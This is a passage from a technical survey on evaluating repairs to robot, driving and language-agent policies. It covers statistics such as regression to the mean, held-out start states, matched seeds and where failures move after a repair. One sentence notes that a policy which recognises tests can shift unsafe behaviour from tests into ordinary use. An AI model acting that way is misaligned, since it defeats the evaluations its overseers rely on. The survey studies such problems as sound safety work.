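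Biagiola and Tonella replayed training failures in three tasks, leaving out the earliest 30 per cent. Replay produced 31 failures in a parking task and 13 in driving, while random tests produced about one in each. For a walking humanoid, replay produced one failure, no better than random. In a second experiment, they used agents whose training had left few failures or uninformative ones. Replay then found one failure in parking, one in walking and two in driving, close to the random results.

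Near misses were more useful for these agents. Testing with a predictor trained on how close each training episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks. Weaker versions of an agent can therefore reveal which conditions are difficult, even when the finished agent can handle the exact cases in which they failed.

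Xu and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by running three finished agents from thousands of start conditions taken from their training logs. Only 2 to 10 per cent of the results changed, but this is misleadingly low because most episodes succeeded both times. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the finished agent failed, depending on what had happened during training.

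| Task | Failure rate where an earlier version failed | Failure rate where it succeeded | Share of final failures that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Walking | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

In walking and driving, the finished agents were about ten times more likely to fail from start conditions where an earlier version had failed. In parking, they were nearly 90 times more likely to. But between 30 and 57 per cent of the finished agents' failures came from start conditions where an earlier version had succeeded. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Xu and colleagues ran each start condition only once. In walking and driving, the earlier versions' overall failure rates were also similar to those of the finished agents, so these two tasks provide little evidence about much weaker agents.

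The predictor in *DreamTest* learns more from the same log by learning to simulate whole episodes step by step, including the agent's actions, rather than only matching start conditions to outcomes. It then estimates how likely each episode is to end in failure. In 50 tests, it found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 in walking and 12.2 in driving. The best older predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference in walking was not statistically significant.

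A repaired policy is a particularly difficult case because the weaker version is the original policy, whose failures the repair deliberately removes. Biagiola and Tonella continued training their agents on the failures each search had found, and the agents learned to succeed in all of them. They did this to check that the tasks were possible, but the result also shows that a list of known failures can quickly stop being useful. A predictor trained only on the original policy could direct most of the tests to situations the repair has already fixed.

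One solution is to train the predictor on the current policy. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for walking and object-handling robots, and collects new failures after each round of repair. But the remaining failures become harder to find as the policy improves. The predictor also only ranks situations by risk, so its scores are not failure probabilities. Another option is to train an attacker against the repaired policy.

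### Rare failures in language models

Kim and colleagues estimated how often three language models gave wrong answers to school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. The models failed on around 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of problems, a rate similar to that of rare safety violations. The failures were highly concentrated. In one type of problem, about 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7.

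Kim and colleagues' method starts with random problems, then repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the values that appear in failures. It then uses weights to estimate the failure rate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for the same precision. But it can't improve its sampling until it has found a failure, and Kim and colleagues report results only where they had observed enough failures. The method is therefore better for measuring how often a known problem occurs than for finding new problems.

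Yang and colleagues study failures caused by a model's random choice of words in response to a fixed prompt. They change the model's parameters to make a chosen event more common, sample texts from the altered model, and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This ratio is a product over the words or word pieces in the text, so small differences multiply. If the original model is 5 per cent more likely than the altered one to choose each of 100 word pieces, the text has a weight of about 131.

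The method was tested on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities could be estimated independently. In the tests that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, the error for these events was typically within a factor of 16 in 95 per cent of repeated runs. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show that a repair has halved a risk.

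## What makes a before-and-after comparison fair?

A policy's violation rate can fall between two tests even if nobody has changed the policy. Suppose a policy has a 10 per cent chance of a violation from each of 1,000 start states. A developer runs one episode from each, and about 100 contain a violation. The developer repairs the policy, runs it again from those 100 start states, and sees about 10 violations. The original policy would have shown the same apparent 90 per cent reduction, because its risk from those start states was always 10 per cent. If it were run again from all 1,000 start states, it would still produce about 100 violations, about 90 of them from the other 900 states.

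Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give a more ordinary one when measured again. The size of the effect depends on how much the risk p varies between start states. On average, the share of violations that recur is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p. If 100 of 1,000 start states have a 55 per cent risk and the other 900 have a 5 per cent risk, the overall rate is still 10 per cent, but about 32 of the 100 violations recur, so the apparent reduction is 68 per cent. If 100 start states always fail and the rest never do, every violation recurs and the effect disappears.

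Counterexample-guided repair is especially prone to this error, because a start state is added to its list only when the policy fails from it. The simplest precaution is to run the original policy again from the same start states and compare the repaired policy's results with those of this second run.

### Failures that do not recur

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures recur in teams of language-model agents working on web tasks. They collected 536 failed runs and reran each task three times without a repair. On average, only 68 per cent of the new runs reproduced the original failure, even though the models ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random choice.

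Most of the other runs also failed. Three methods restart the whole task, and two of them also give the agents feedback. The best of the three completed only 6.9 per cent of the failed tasks within three attempts. A developer who counted only the original kind of failure would therefore see it drop by about a third without any repair, even though the agents still failed at nearly all the tasks.

To test whether a repair worked or the agents just got lucky, Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded messages and tool results up to the point of the repair, then let the agents continue. The failure recurred in 81 per cent of runs without a repair. When given one targeted correction at that point, the agents completed 20 per cent of the tasks.

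Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, build the comparison into their measure of a repair. They take a failed run, replace one action, and let the agent continue from there many times. The net gain of replacing action a with a′ after history h is

net gain = P(success | h, a′) − P(success | h, a)

A fair comparison reruns the original action as well as its replacement, because the original may succeed on another attempt. In one test, a small language model had failed at customer-service conversations from a benchmark called τ²-bench. When it continued from the original actions again, it succeeded half the time. A replacement that also succeeded half the time would appear to fix half the failures, but its net gain would be zero.

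Liao and Liang also asked whether further training removes the need for repairs. They call a position in a run worth repairing if the best replacement there raises the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. They split the original agent's runs in half and checked how many of the positions worth repairing according to the first half were not according to the second. They then repeated the check, replacing the second half with runs of an agent that had received further training. The table compares a larger τ²-bench agent with one that does household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld.

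| | τ²-bench | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training | 64.1% | 11.6% |
| Success rate after training | 63.8% | 21.0–45.6% |
| Disagreement between halves of the original agent's runs | 50% | 4% |
| Disagreement between original and trained agents | 48% | 44–51% |

On τ²-bench, there is no evidence that training removed the need for any repair, although the last row makes training look as effective there as in ALFWorld. Two halves of the unchanged agent's runs disagreed just as often as the runs before and after training. Liao and Liang attribute the disagreement between halves to having only three runs in each and many gains close to the threshold. In ALFWorld, chance explains only about 4 percentage points of the 44 to 51 per cent.

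### Held-out start states

Rerunning the original policy does not show whether a repair works on start states outside the list. The repaired policy could memorise a safe action for each of the 100 failing start states and leave the other risks unchanged. The developer can detect this by testing on held-out start states, which are used only for evaluation. Drawing these at random from the situations the policy will meet also avoids regression to the mean, because they were not chosen for having failed.

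Held-out start states chosen because the original policy failed from them do not have this second advantage. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, restarts every policy it compares from the same held-out failure points, with three random seeds for each, and also tests the policies from ordinary starts. If the original policy also runs again from these failure points, the comparison is fair, but it covers only difficult situations. *FailPoint-X* also counts simulator errors as failures, so a method cannot score higher because errors removed its hardest runs.

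A fall in the violation rate on random held-out start states is evidence that the policy became safer for that distribution of starts. It does not show that the repair caused the fall, or that the policy is safer under other conditions.

### A debugging loop with separate evaluation states

Cascioli and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests of repair on held-out start states. Their policies are ensembles of 20 decision trees trained to imitate neural networks. Each tree checks a series of conditions on the state, such as whether the speed is below 3, to reach a leaf with a score for every action. The policy adds the scores from all the trees and takes the available action with the highest total.

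The debugging loop has four parts:

1. Fuzzing runs the policy from a fixed set of 10,000 debugging states, favouring random outcomes that lead towards failure.
2. Fault analysis finds the action in each unsafe run that first made safety impossible to guarantee.
3. Repair changes the policy so that it no longer chooses any of the faulty actions found so far in the states where they occurred.
4. If fuzzing and fault analysis find nothing new, a verifier looks for any remaining unsafe run. If it finds one, the loop continues from step 2.

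The repair changes the scores in the leaves as little as possible. Suppose the total score in a faulty state is 2.1 for accelerating and 1.8 for braking. Lowering the score for accelerating by slightly more than 0.3 in one leaf is enough to make the policy brake. The policy also becomes less likely to accelerate in other states that reach that leaf, so the repair can prevent faults that fuzzing never found. If two faults reach all the same leaves but need different corrections, the method adds a tree that separates them.

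Cascioli and colleagues then evaluate the policy from another 10,000 start states that are not among the debugging states. A start state counts as unsafe if any possible run from it, however unlikely, ends in failure. They check this by listing every state the policy can reach or, where there are too many, by running 100 episodes. The goal rate is the share of runs that reach the goal, with 100 runs from each start state.

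One baseline for a general repair adds penalty trees to the original policy. Each tree lowers the score of the faulty action in one faulty state and leaves every other state unchanged. Both methods receive the same list of faults, so the difference between their results measures how far the general repair extends beyond known faults.

The table shows ten of the benchmark versions. In the truck benchmarks, a truck must deliver packages without driving past the end of a road. Numbers in brackets distinguish versions of the same benchmark, and an asterisk marks versions without separate evaluation states. All figures are percentages.

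| Benchmark | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, general repair | Unsafe, penalty trees | Goal, original | Goal, general repair | Goal, penalty trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way truck (17, 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| One-way truck (30, 20) | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
| One-way truck, ice and parking (15, 10) | 99.6 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| One-way truck, ice and parking (30, 20) | 99.9 | 21.1 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
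| Two-way truck (30, 20) | 80.9 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two-way truck, ice (15, 10) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Car following | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| Aircraft parts (5)* | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Blocksworld CI* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Blocksworld CA* | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 92.7 |

Cascioli and colleagues tried 47 versions. The loop ran out of time or memory on nine of them before producing a result. The general repair lowered the unsafe share on 35 of the other 38, and no safe policy existed for the remaining three. It also left fewer unsafe start states than the penalty trees on 34 of the 38. This is strong evidence that the repair generalises beyond the faults on its list.

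The share of start states that are unsafe can be much higher than the violation rate. On the icy one-way road (15, 10), the original policy was unsafe from 99.6 per cent of start states but still reached the goal in 91.6 per cent of runs, so at most 8.4 per cent of its runs failed. The repair removed the unsafe start states, but the goal rate did not rise.

The same row shows that a repair can do well on held-out start states even if it only fixes faults already found. Penalty trees change the policy only in the exact states where the loop found faults, yet they cut the unsafe share on held-out start states from 99.6 to 28.7 per cent. Runs from different start states must have passed through the same faulty states, so a new start state does not guarantee a new situation. In the car-following benchmark, where positions and speeds vary continuously and exact states seldom recur, the penalty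 trees had no measurable effect.

The comparison is a little unfair to the penalty trees. After each round, the loop searched for the general repair's mistakes and added them to the list, but no loop did this for the penalty trees. If blocking one action made the policy choose another unsafe action, nobody looked for the new fault. The results show that the general repair performs better with the same list, but they don't rule out that penalty trees could match it.

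### Benchmarks without separate states, and policies without proof

Cascioli and colleagues used every start state for both debugging and evaluation in five of the 21 versions in the main results, and in seven of all 47, because these versions had too few start states to split between the two. They argue that it then doesn't matter whether the repair transfers to other start states. This is reasonable if the list includes every start state the policy will ever face, because the result is then a complete count, but it provides no evidence about new start states.

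A result of 0.0 per cent on the evaluation states does not prove that a policy is safe. The general repair achieved this result on 21 versions, but the verifiers could prove only nine of those policies safe, six of which are in the main results. They ran out of time or memory on the other 12. As many as four of the 10,000 evaluation states could be unsafe and the result would still round to 0.0 per cent.

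The verifier sometimes made a large difference to the repair itself. Without it, the loop stopped as soon as it found no new faults. On two versions of the icy two-way road, this left 29.3 and 45.9 per cent of evaluation states unsafe. The verifier supplied unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed, so the loop continued and reduced both figures to 0.0 per cent. The separate evaluation states would have revealed the remaining failures even without the verifier.

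### When the goal rate falls

In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks and must never leave too many on the table. On the CA version, the general repair removed the last 1.3 per cent of unsafe start states, but the goal rate fell from 91.8 to 37.3 per cent because, Cascioli and colleagues explain, the repaired policy moved in cycles. The penalty trees removed only about a third of the unsafe start states but raised the goal rate slightly. On the CI version, which had a single fault, the penalty trees removed every unsafe start state and kept the goal rate at 92.8 per cent, so the narrower repair was clearly better.

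After repair, the goal rate fell from 17.2 to 13.8 per cent on the icy two-way road (15, 10), although Cascioli and colleagues call Blocksworld the only exception to their finding that policies became safer without reaching the goal less often. On six other versions, the goal rate was zero before the repair as well as after it, so those versions could not have shown a decline. Still, the rate rose or stayed the same on most of the rest, sometimes because the original policy had been crashing before it could reach the goal.

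### Matched random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the sequence of random events in a simulator. If the developer tests the original and repaired policies with the same seeds, both begin in the same start states and, at least initially, encounter the same random events. The developer can then compare the policies episode by episode.

Suppose each policy runs on the same 1,000 seeds, with these results:

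| | Repaired policy violates | Repaired policy is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy violates | 20 | 10 |
| Original policy is safe | 1 | 969 |

The violation rate fell from 3 to 2.1 per cent. If the two sets of episodes were unrelated, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. But the policies gave different results on only 11 seeds, and the repaired policy did better on 10 of them. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. On the other seed, the repair may have introduced a violation, which the two rates alone would not show.

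Matching episodes by random seed has limits. Once the repaired policy takes a different action, the same random numbers may determine different events, so the episodes become less comparable. Some systems also give different results when rerun with the same seed. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tests robot policies with a corrector that takes over for a few dozen steps when a run seems to be failing. Without any correction, three runs from the same seed included both successes and failures for 39 to 60 per cent of seeds, compared with the 75 per cent expected if each outcome were a fair coin toss.

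The paper therefore calls for a placebo, which means rerunning failed runs without any correction to measure how often they succeed anyway. None of the runtime-correction studies it surveyed subtracts this success rate. The paper also found that the original policy's success rate changed between separate rounds of testing by more than chance could explain. Testing the original policy last month and the repaired one today could therefore produce a difference even if the repair had no effect and the seeds were the same. Testing both in the same round avoids this problem.

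### The same effort without the repair

Retraining a policy on its failures exposes it to examples of safe behaviour, but also gives it more training. A policy that was not fully trained might have improved just as much from ordinary training. To separate the two effects, the developer can train a copy of the original policy on ordinary episodes for the same number of steps, with the same settings.

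Suppose that a developer applies these controls to the policy from the start of this section and measures the following violation rates.

| Policy | Start states that failed once | Held-out start states |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 100% | 10% |
| Original, second run | 10% | 10% |
| Extra training only | 7% | 7% |
| Repaired | 1% | 5% |

The violation rate in the middle column falls by 99 percentage points from the first figure to the last, but regression to the mean accounts for 90 of those points and extra training for another three. On new start states, the repair itself lowers the rate only from 7 to 5 per cent. The lower rate of 1 per cent applies only to the start states used in the repair.

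Many studies still lack this control, though a comparison on Super Mario, described in the next section, includes extended training. Cascioli and colleagues trained their original policies to imitate neural networks, using only 1,000 runs of those networks, and did not test whether more runs would also have made the policies safer. However, the unsafe share tended to fall as they repaired more of the fault list, which is evidence that the repairs caused the improvement.

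A repair that works by trying again should be compared with the same number of attempts without the repair. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studies agents that write programs to control a robot and receive feedback after a failure. Its comparisons include trying again with no feedback and trying again with feedback from a different episode, preferably one with a different kind of failure. If the irrelevant feedback works as well as the correct feedback, the agent is not benefiting from the diagnosis of its failure.

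A developer can test whether one part of a system provides its safety by removing that part. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) did this in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated drone that flies a vertical loop beneath a ceiling. A final layer adjusts each action so that a safe way back remains available. When they removed this layer from the trained policy, no episode was safe. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe, but the drone followed its path 41 to 45 per cent less accurately. The safety therefore came from the layer, and much of the accuracy came from training with it.

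### Repeating the repair

Two repairs with the same method and data can produce different policies because training involves random choices. Liao and Liang trained two ALFWorld agents with different random seeds on the same corrected actions, chosen with the help of a planning program that could see the full state of the simulation. These agents succeeded in 46 and 36 per cent of runs. Another two, trained on corrections chosen without the planner, succeeded in 31 and 21 per cent. The planner's corrections were better by about 15 percentage points on average, but comparing one agent from each pair could have given a difference anywhere from 5 to 25 points.

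Yun and colleagues trained ten policies with each method for the drone and ten for a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane, then ran each policy for 1,000 episodes. With constrained policy optimization, a standard method that limits expected cost, 70 per cent of the drone's episodes across all ten policies were safe. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst policies, was 83.3 per cent. Both figures would result if seven policies were safe in every episode and three in none, since leaving out the two best and two worst would leave five safe policies out of six.

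If this is what happened, a developer who trained only one policy would have concluded that the method was either perfect or useless. Running that policy for 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000 would not have helped, because extra episodes only give more information about that one policy. A developer who plans to deploy one finished network needs many episodes of that network, but showing that the repair method works requires several repairs, preferably of several original policies.

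### Choosing a checkpoint

During a repair, developers often save copies of the policy (checkpoints) and keep the one with the best test result. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true violation rate of 2 per cent, and the developer tests each on 100 episodes. There is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will show no violations in its test. If the developer chooses that checkpoint and reports its test result, the repair will seem to have eliminated violations. On 1,000 new episodes, the number Yun and colleagues ran for each policy, the same checkpoint would have about 20 violations.

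Choosing the repaired checkpoint with the best results also leads to regression to the mean, because the developer is selecting good results instead of bad ones. Using one set of episodes to choose the checkpoint and another to evaluate it avoids this problem. The second set gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen policy, but only if the developer does not choose again after seeing the result. Checkpoints of the original policy and the copy with extra training need to be chosen in the same way, since comparing the best of ten repaired checkpoints with the last checkpoint of the original would favour the repair.

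The same applies to choosing a repair method's settings. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tests a method that helps robot policies recover from mistakes. The settings for each of three policies were chosen on one set of long tasks using seeds 1000 to 3000, and seeds 4000 to 5000 were kept for checking. On the seeds kept for checking, the chosen settings improved one policy by 7.2 percentage points, so that improvement did not depend on the seeds used to choose the settings.

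However, evaluating a policy with new seeds does not test it on new tasks. For the policy that benefited most, the method cut failures by 48.2 per cent on the long tasks but by only 19.6 per cent across all four sets of tasks. Tuning the settings on the long tasks may have contributed to the difference, but those tasks also left the most room for improvement.

When there are too few runs to set some aside permanently, each run can be used to choose a repair in some splits of the data and to score the chosen repair in others. For most of their comparisons, Liao and Liang had ten runs of each possible repair. They used five to choose a repair and the other five to score it, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. They also showed that using the same runs for both can be misleading. In 34 cases where two models seemed to need different repairs, the advantage of one model's own repair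 was 14 percentage points in the runs used to select the cases, but 2 points in new runs.

The policy used in the tests also matters. Liao and Liang found that repairs chosen by testing a larger model raised the smaller agent's success rate by 25 percentage points less than repairs chosen from the agent's own runs. Even substituting a later version of the same agent, after one round of training, led to a loss of 55 to 60 points. Testing the agent itself but always taking its most likely output, although it would choose outputs at random in use, led to a loss of 8 to 13 points. A developer should therefore choose and evaluate a repair with the exact version and settings that will be in use, and repeat the evaluation if either changes.

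## Has the unsafe behaviour gone, or has it moved?

A fair comparison can show that a repair lowered the violation rate, but the rate alone does not show where the remaining violations occur. Displacement occurs when unsafe behaviour falls where the developer measured it but rises in other states, for other hazards or under other conditions. For example, the cleaning robot that turned back on low battery ran out of energy less often but began to collide with things. If a policy can recognise a test, unsafe behaviour can also move from tests to ordinary use.

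### Why failures move

Correcting one action of a neural network usually changes others, as with the fine-tuned cruise-control controllers, because the same parameters determine the action in every state. Suppose a very simple policy makes the car approaching the parked lorry brake when the gap in metres is less than k times its speed in metres per second. With k = 1.9 and a speed of 20, it brakes at gaps under 38 metres, so it holds its speed at 40 metres and later crashes. Raising k to 2.1 moves the threshold to 42 metres, and the car stops in time. But on a motorway at 30 metres per second, the same change moves the threshold from 57 to 63 metres. A car driving 60 metres behind steady traffic now brakes unnecessarily, and a van close behind may hit it.

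A robot may fail with only one unfamiliar container, but if the repair changes a shared network, the developer has to recheck everything else the robot could do before. *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls this a retraining tax. Adding a separate skill for the difficult situation and leaving the old parameters alone does not fully solve the problem. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) points out that the rule for switching to the new skill can trigger at the wrong moment and spoil a run that used to succeed.

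A repaired policy can also fail in new places because it gets further. A car that no longer hits the lorry drives on to the next junction, where it may run a red light. The original policy might have run the same light, but its episodes ended before it got there. The car can now do harm at the junction even though the repair has not made the policy worse at junctions, and a test that ends just after the car passes the lorry would not detect that harm.

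### Fixed, persisting and new failures

Suppose a developer runs the original and repaired policies from the same 10,000 held-out start states, and failures fall from 500 to 300.

| | Repaired policy fails | Repaired policy succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy fails | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Original policy succeeds | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The repair fixed 400 of the original policy's 500 failures, but the other 100 persisted and the repaired policy has 200 new ones. The failure rate fell by 40 per cent, but a test on only the 500 start states where the original policy failed would show an 80 per cent reduction, because the new failures all start from other states. Two-thirds of the repaired policy's failures are new, so a second repair based on the original list of failures would miss most of them.

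If the repair had fixed 200 failures and caused none, the failure rate would be the same. The new failures matter to anyone who relied on the original policy in situations it handled well. In the table, about 2 per cent of those situations now end in failure.

McNemar's test checks whether the overall improvement could be due to chance. Like the earlier comparison on matched random seeds, it uses only the start states where the results differ:

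z = (fixed − new) / √(fixed + new)

Here z = 200 / √600, or about 8.2, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The test does not show whether the same is true of the 200 new failures.

### When the unchanged policy also has new failures

In a random environment, the second run of the original policy, which guards against regression to the mean, also shows how many new failures to expect by chance. Suppose this run also has 500 failures, 350 of them from start states that failed in the first run.

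| Compared with the original's first run | Original, second run | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 150 | 400 |
| Persisting | 350 | 100 |
| New | 150 | 200 |

The original policy has 150 new failures without any repair. If the repair had not raised the risk from any start state, the repaired policy would have about 150 new failures or fewer. The repaired policy has 200, so the repair probably caused at least 50. The repair may have caused all 200 if it also removed the original policy's occasional failures.

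Running both policies ten more times from each of the 200 start states would help to show which new failures are real. If both policies fail about half the time from a start state, the apparent new failure there was due to chance. If the original policy never fails from that state and the repaired one usually does, the new failure is real.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, encountered this problem with simulated drones that follow written instructions. They repaired a policy in three rounds. In each round, they returned the simulator to moments before a failure, tried other actions, let the policy continue flying after each one, and then trained it on the actions that worked. The policy originally learned by imitation, not reinforcement, but the same comparison applies.

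On 3,005 test routes, the success rate rose from 46.4 to 67.5 per cent. These rates and the reported value of z imply that the repair fixed about 900 failures, while 710 persisted and 270 were new. Flying the same policy twice changed the result on about a quarter of routes, which would produce some 375 new failures without any repair. The results are therefore no evidence that the repair caused new failures, although they do not rule it out.

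### Results by hazard and by region

To find displacement, a developer has to divide the results into groups. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 start states in the earlier example are in town and 2,000 are on a motorway, and the failures are two kinds of collision.

| Road and type of collision | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Town, car hits something ahead | 400 | 60 |
| Town, another vehicle hits it from behind | 20 | 40 |
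| Motorway, car hits something ahead | 60 | 40 |
| Motorway, another vehicle hits it from behind | 20 | 160 |

Total failures still fall from 500 to 300, but the failure rate on motorways rises from 4 to 10 per cent. If half of the car's real trips are on motorways, its overall failure rate rises from 4.6 to 5.6 per cent. The repair makes this car more dangerous, but the repaired car passed a test on random held-out start states because too few of those states were on motorways.

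Dividing results by hazard also shows when a persisting failure has changed type. If the original car hit the lorry and the repaired car, starting from the same state, is hit from behind, that start state counts as persisting even though the repair replaced one failure with another.

The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results. If a repair has no effect in any of 20 independent groups, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant change, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Small groups may also contain too few failures for the developer to detect a real increase.

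Wu and colleagues report how each flight ended, as a percentage of all test routes:

| Failure | Original | After three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 38.6 | 19.1 |
| Flying away from the target | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Getting stuck | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Landing too early | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Running out of time | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The repair halved collisions, but more than five times as many flights ran out of time. Some increase is expected, because flights that no longer crash can run out of time instead. In the test, running out of time only means failing to finish the task, but for a real drone it could mean an empty battery in mid-air. When Wu and colleagues repaired a different starting policy, collisions fell from 29.0 to 17.9 per cent of routes, while early landings rose from 1.3 to 2.9 per cent, a trade whose value depends on where the drone lands.

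The benefit also varied by region. The success rate rose by 27 percentage points in environments where the drone had trained and by 26 points on routes with unfamiliar objects, but by only 9 points in environments it had never visited. No region became worse, so this is not displacement, but the average gain of 21 points would mislead a developer who planned to use the drone somewhere new.

The repaired drones also flew higher. The median peak altitude rose from 10 to 36 metres, because many of the successful corrections were to climb over an obstacle. To check whether altitude explained the improvement, Wu and colleagues limited flights on 999 routes to 15 metres above the start. The repaired policy kept about four-fifths of its gain. But flying higher could expose a real drone to hazards, such as strong winds or other aircraft, that are not among the five failures in the table.

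### Why old tests go out of date

A test suite often starts the policy in situations that were dangerous for the original version. A repaired policy may no longer reach those situations, or may reach others that nobody tested. Wu and colleagues looked at training routes where the policy failed both before and after one round of repair. The two failures were typically 40 metres apart. When one policy flew the same routes twice, its failures were about 13 metres apart, although this comparison covers only 56 routes.

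The repaired policy also recovered more often from the original policy's mistakes. Wu and colleagues took situations for which they had found a correction, repeated the original faulty action, and then let different versions of the policy continue. The original policy continued flying successfully in 27 per cent of cases, and later versions did so in 57 to 67 per cent. A test built around the old mistakes would therefore become easier with each round of repair, even if new mistakes appeared elsewhere.

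Reusing old failures was also less effective than collecting new ones. After the first round, the success rate was 57.6 per cent. Training again on that round's corrections raised it to 60.3 per cent, while training on corrections of new failures from the repaired policy raised it to 66.0 per cent. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) also collects new data from each updated robot policy, because the update exposes the robot to new states and a wider range of failures.

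Rebuilding a test suite takes four steps:

1. Run the repaired policy from start states drawn from ordinary use, and record the states it visits.
2. Search for failures from those states with at least as much effort as in the search on the original policy.
3. Run the original policy on the new tests, to determine which failures it already had.
4. Keep the old tests, in case a later repair brings back an old failure.

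A search for failures of the repaired policy is biased against that policy, just as the old list was biased in its favour. Comparing failure rates before and after repair therefore still requires random held-out start states.

### Repairing a policy for Super Mario Bros.

Both problems, failures outside the test suite and failures introduced by the repair, occurred in an experiment by Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, 2024). They trained policies to play levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to the right past pits and enemies. Losing a life counted as a violation.

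To build the tests, a search program first looked for any way to finish the level. Whenever the character died, the program went back to an earlier point and tried something else. The points it returned to, called boundary states, are dangerous but survivable, because the program found both actions that led to death and a route that avoided it. Level 3 had 31 boundary states and Level 4 had 16.

Each test replays the search program's actions up to a boundary state, then lets the policy take over for a fixed number of steps. The test ends before the next boundary state so that the tests are independent. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance of a random action, to check whether the policy can survive small errors. The policy fails if the character dies.

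The repair teaches the policy what to do near the boundary states where it failed. A fuzzer produced thousands of variations on the search program's route by inserting, removing and replacing actions. It favoured runs that earned high rewards or reached new states. Tappler and colleagues used the parts of successful runs near each failed test as demonstrations. They then trained the policy for another 5,000 episodes on a mix of these demonstrations and its own recent experience. They raised the share of demonstrations gradually from zero to a half so that the policy would not change too abruptly.

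For comparison, they gave the original policy another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training, the same number used in two rounds of repair, including the 5,000 episodes for fuzzing. They repeated each procedure five times.

On Level 3, the original policy played badly, and the extra training did not make it safer or more successful. After the first repair, the policy failed almost none of the tests, but its reward was still low. It was dying at a point in the level that the test suite did not cover. A developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the repair had worked.

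The problem showed up in the reward because the reward was measured over whole episodes, while each test covered a short section of the level. Tappler and colleagues used episode lengths to find where the agent was dying, and added demonstrations from those parts of the level. After a second, stronger repair, the reward rose and the test failures stayed low.

On Level 4, where the original policy already earned high rewards, the first repair made the policy less safe overall. The repaired policy passed most of the tests it had previously failed, but it began to fail others. The second repair used the failures from both rounds and removed most of them, though the policy still failed one test in three of the five runs. Extra training also made the policy less safe on this level, even though the reward penalised deaths.

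This is good evidence that more of the same training would not have produced the improvement, but it does not show that choosing demonstrations near the failures caused it, because the comparison policy received no demonstrations. A third group, trained on demonstrations from random parts of the level, would have separated the effect of choosing demonstrations near the failures from the effect of receiving any demonstrations. All the repairs on a level also started from one original policy, and the same tests were used to choose the demonstrations and to measure the result.

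Tappler and colleagues applied the same method to an agent that had to cross three rooms without touching lava. They report that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062 after the repair, while extra training did not reduce it. The 0.16 may be a misprint for 0.016, because the scale of their chart ends at about 0.03. If so, the repair removed about 60 per cent of the failures, not 96 per cent.

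### Keeping behaviour that already works

One way to limit displacement is to train the policy on its successes as well as its failures. In each round, Wu and colleagues gave a fifth of the training weight to about 2,000 states from successful flights. In these states, the policy learned to repeat the action it would already have taken.

Without this precaution, the success rate after the first round was almost the same, 57.5 per cent instead of 57.6. But collisions rose from 29.5 to 32.0 per cent of routes, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The repairs contained many turns, and the policy had started to turn more often everywhere, in 19.6 per cent of its actions instead of 15.8. Someone who measured only the success rate would have concluded that the precaution was useless.

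Other methods check for lost abilities before they accept a repair. *RoboEvo²* (2026) stores some of a robot's abilities as separate skills. It keeps a change to a skill only if the robot completes the task it had failed and still succeeds at earlier tasks that used the same skill. *Sequential Recovery Updates* is stricter and requires the repaired controller to reproduce its recorded successful runs exactly.

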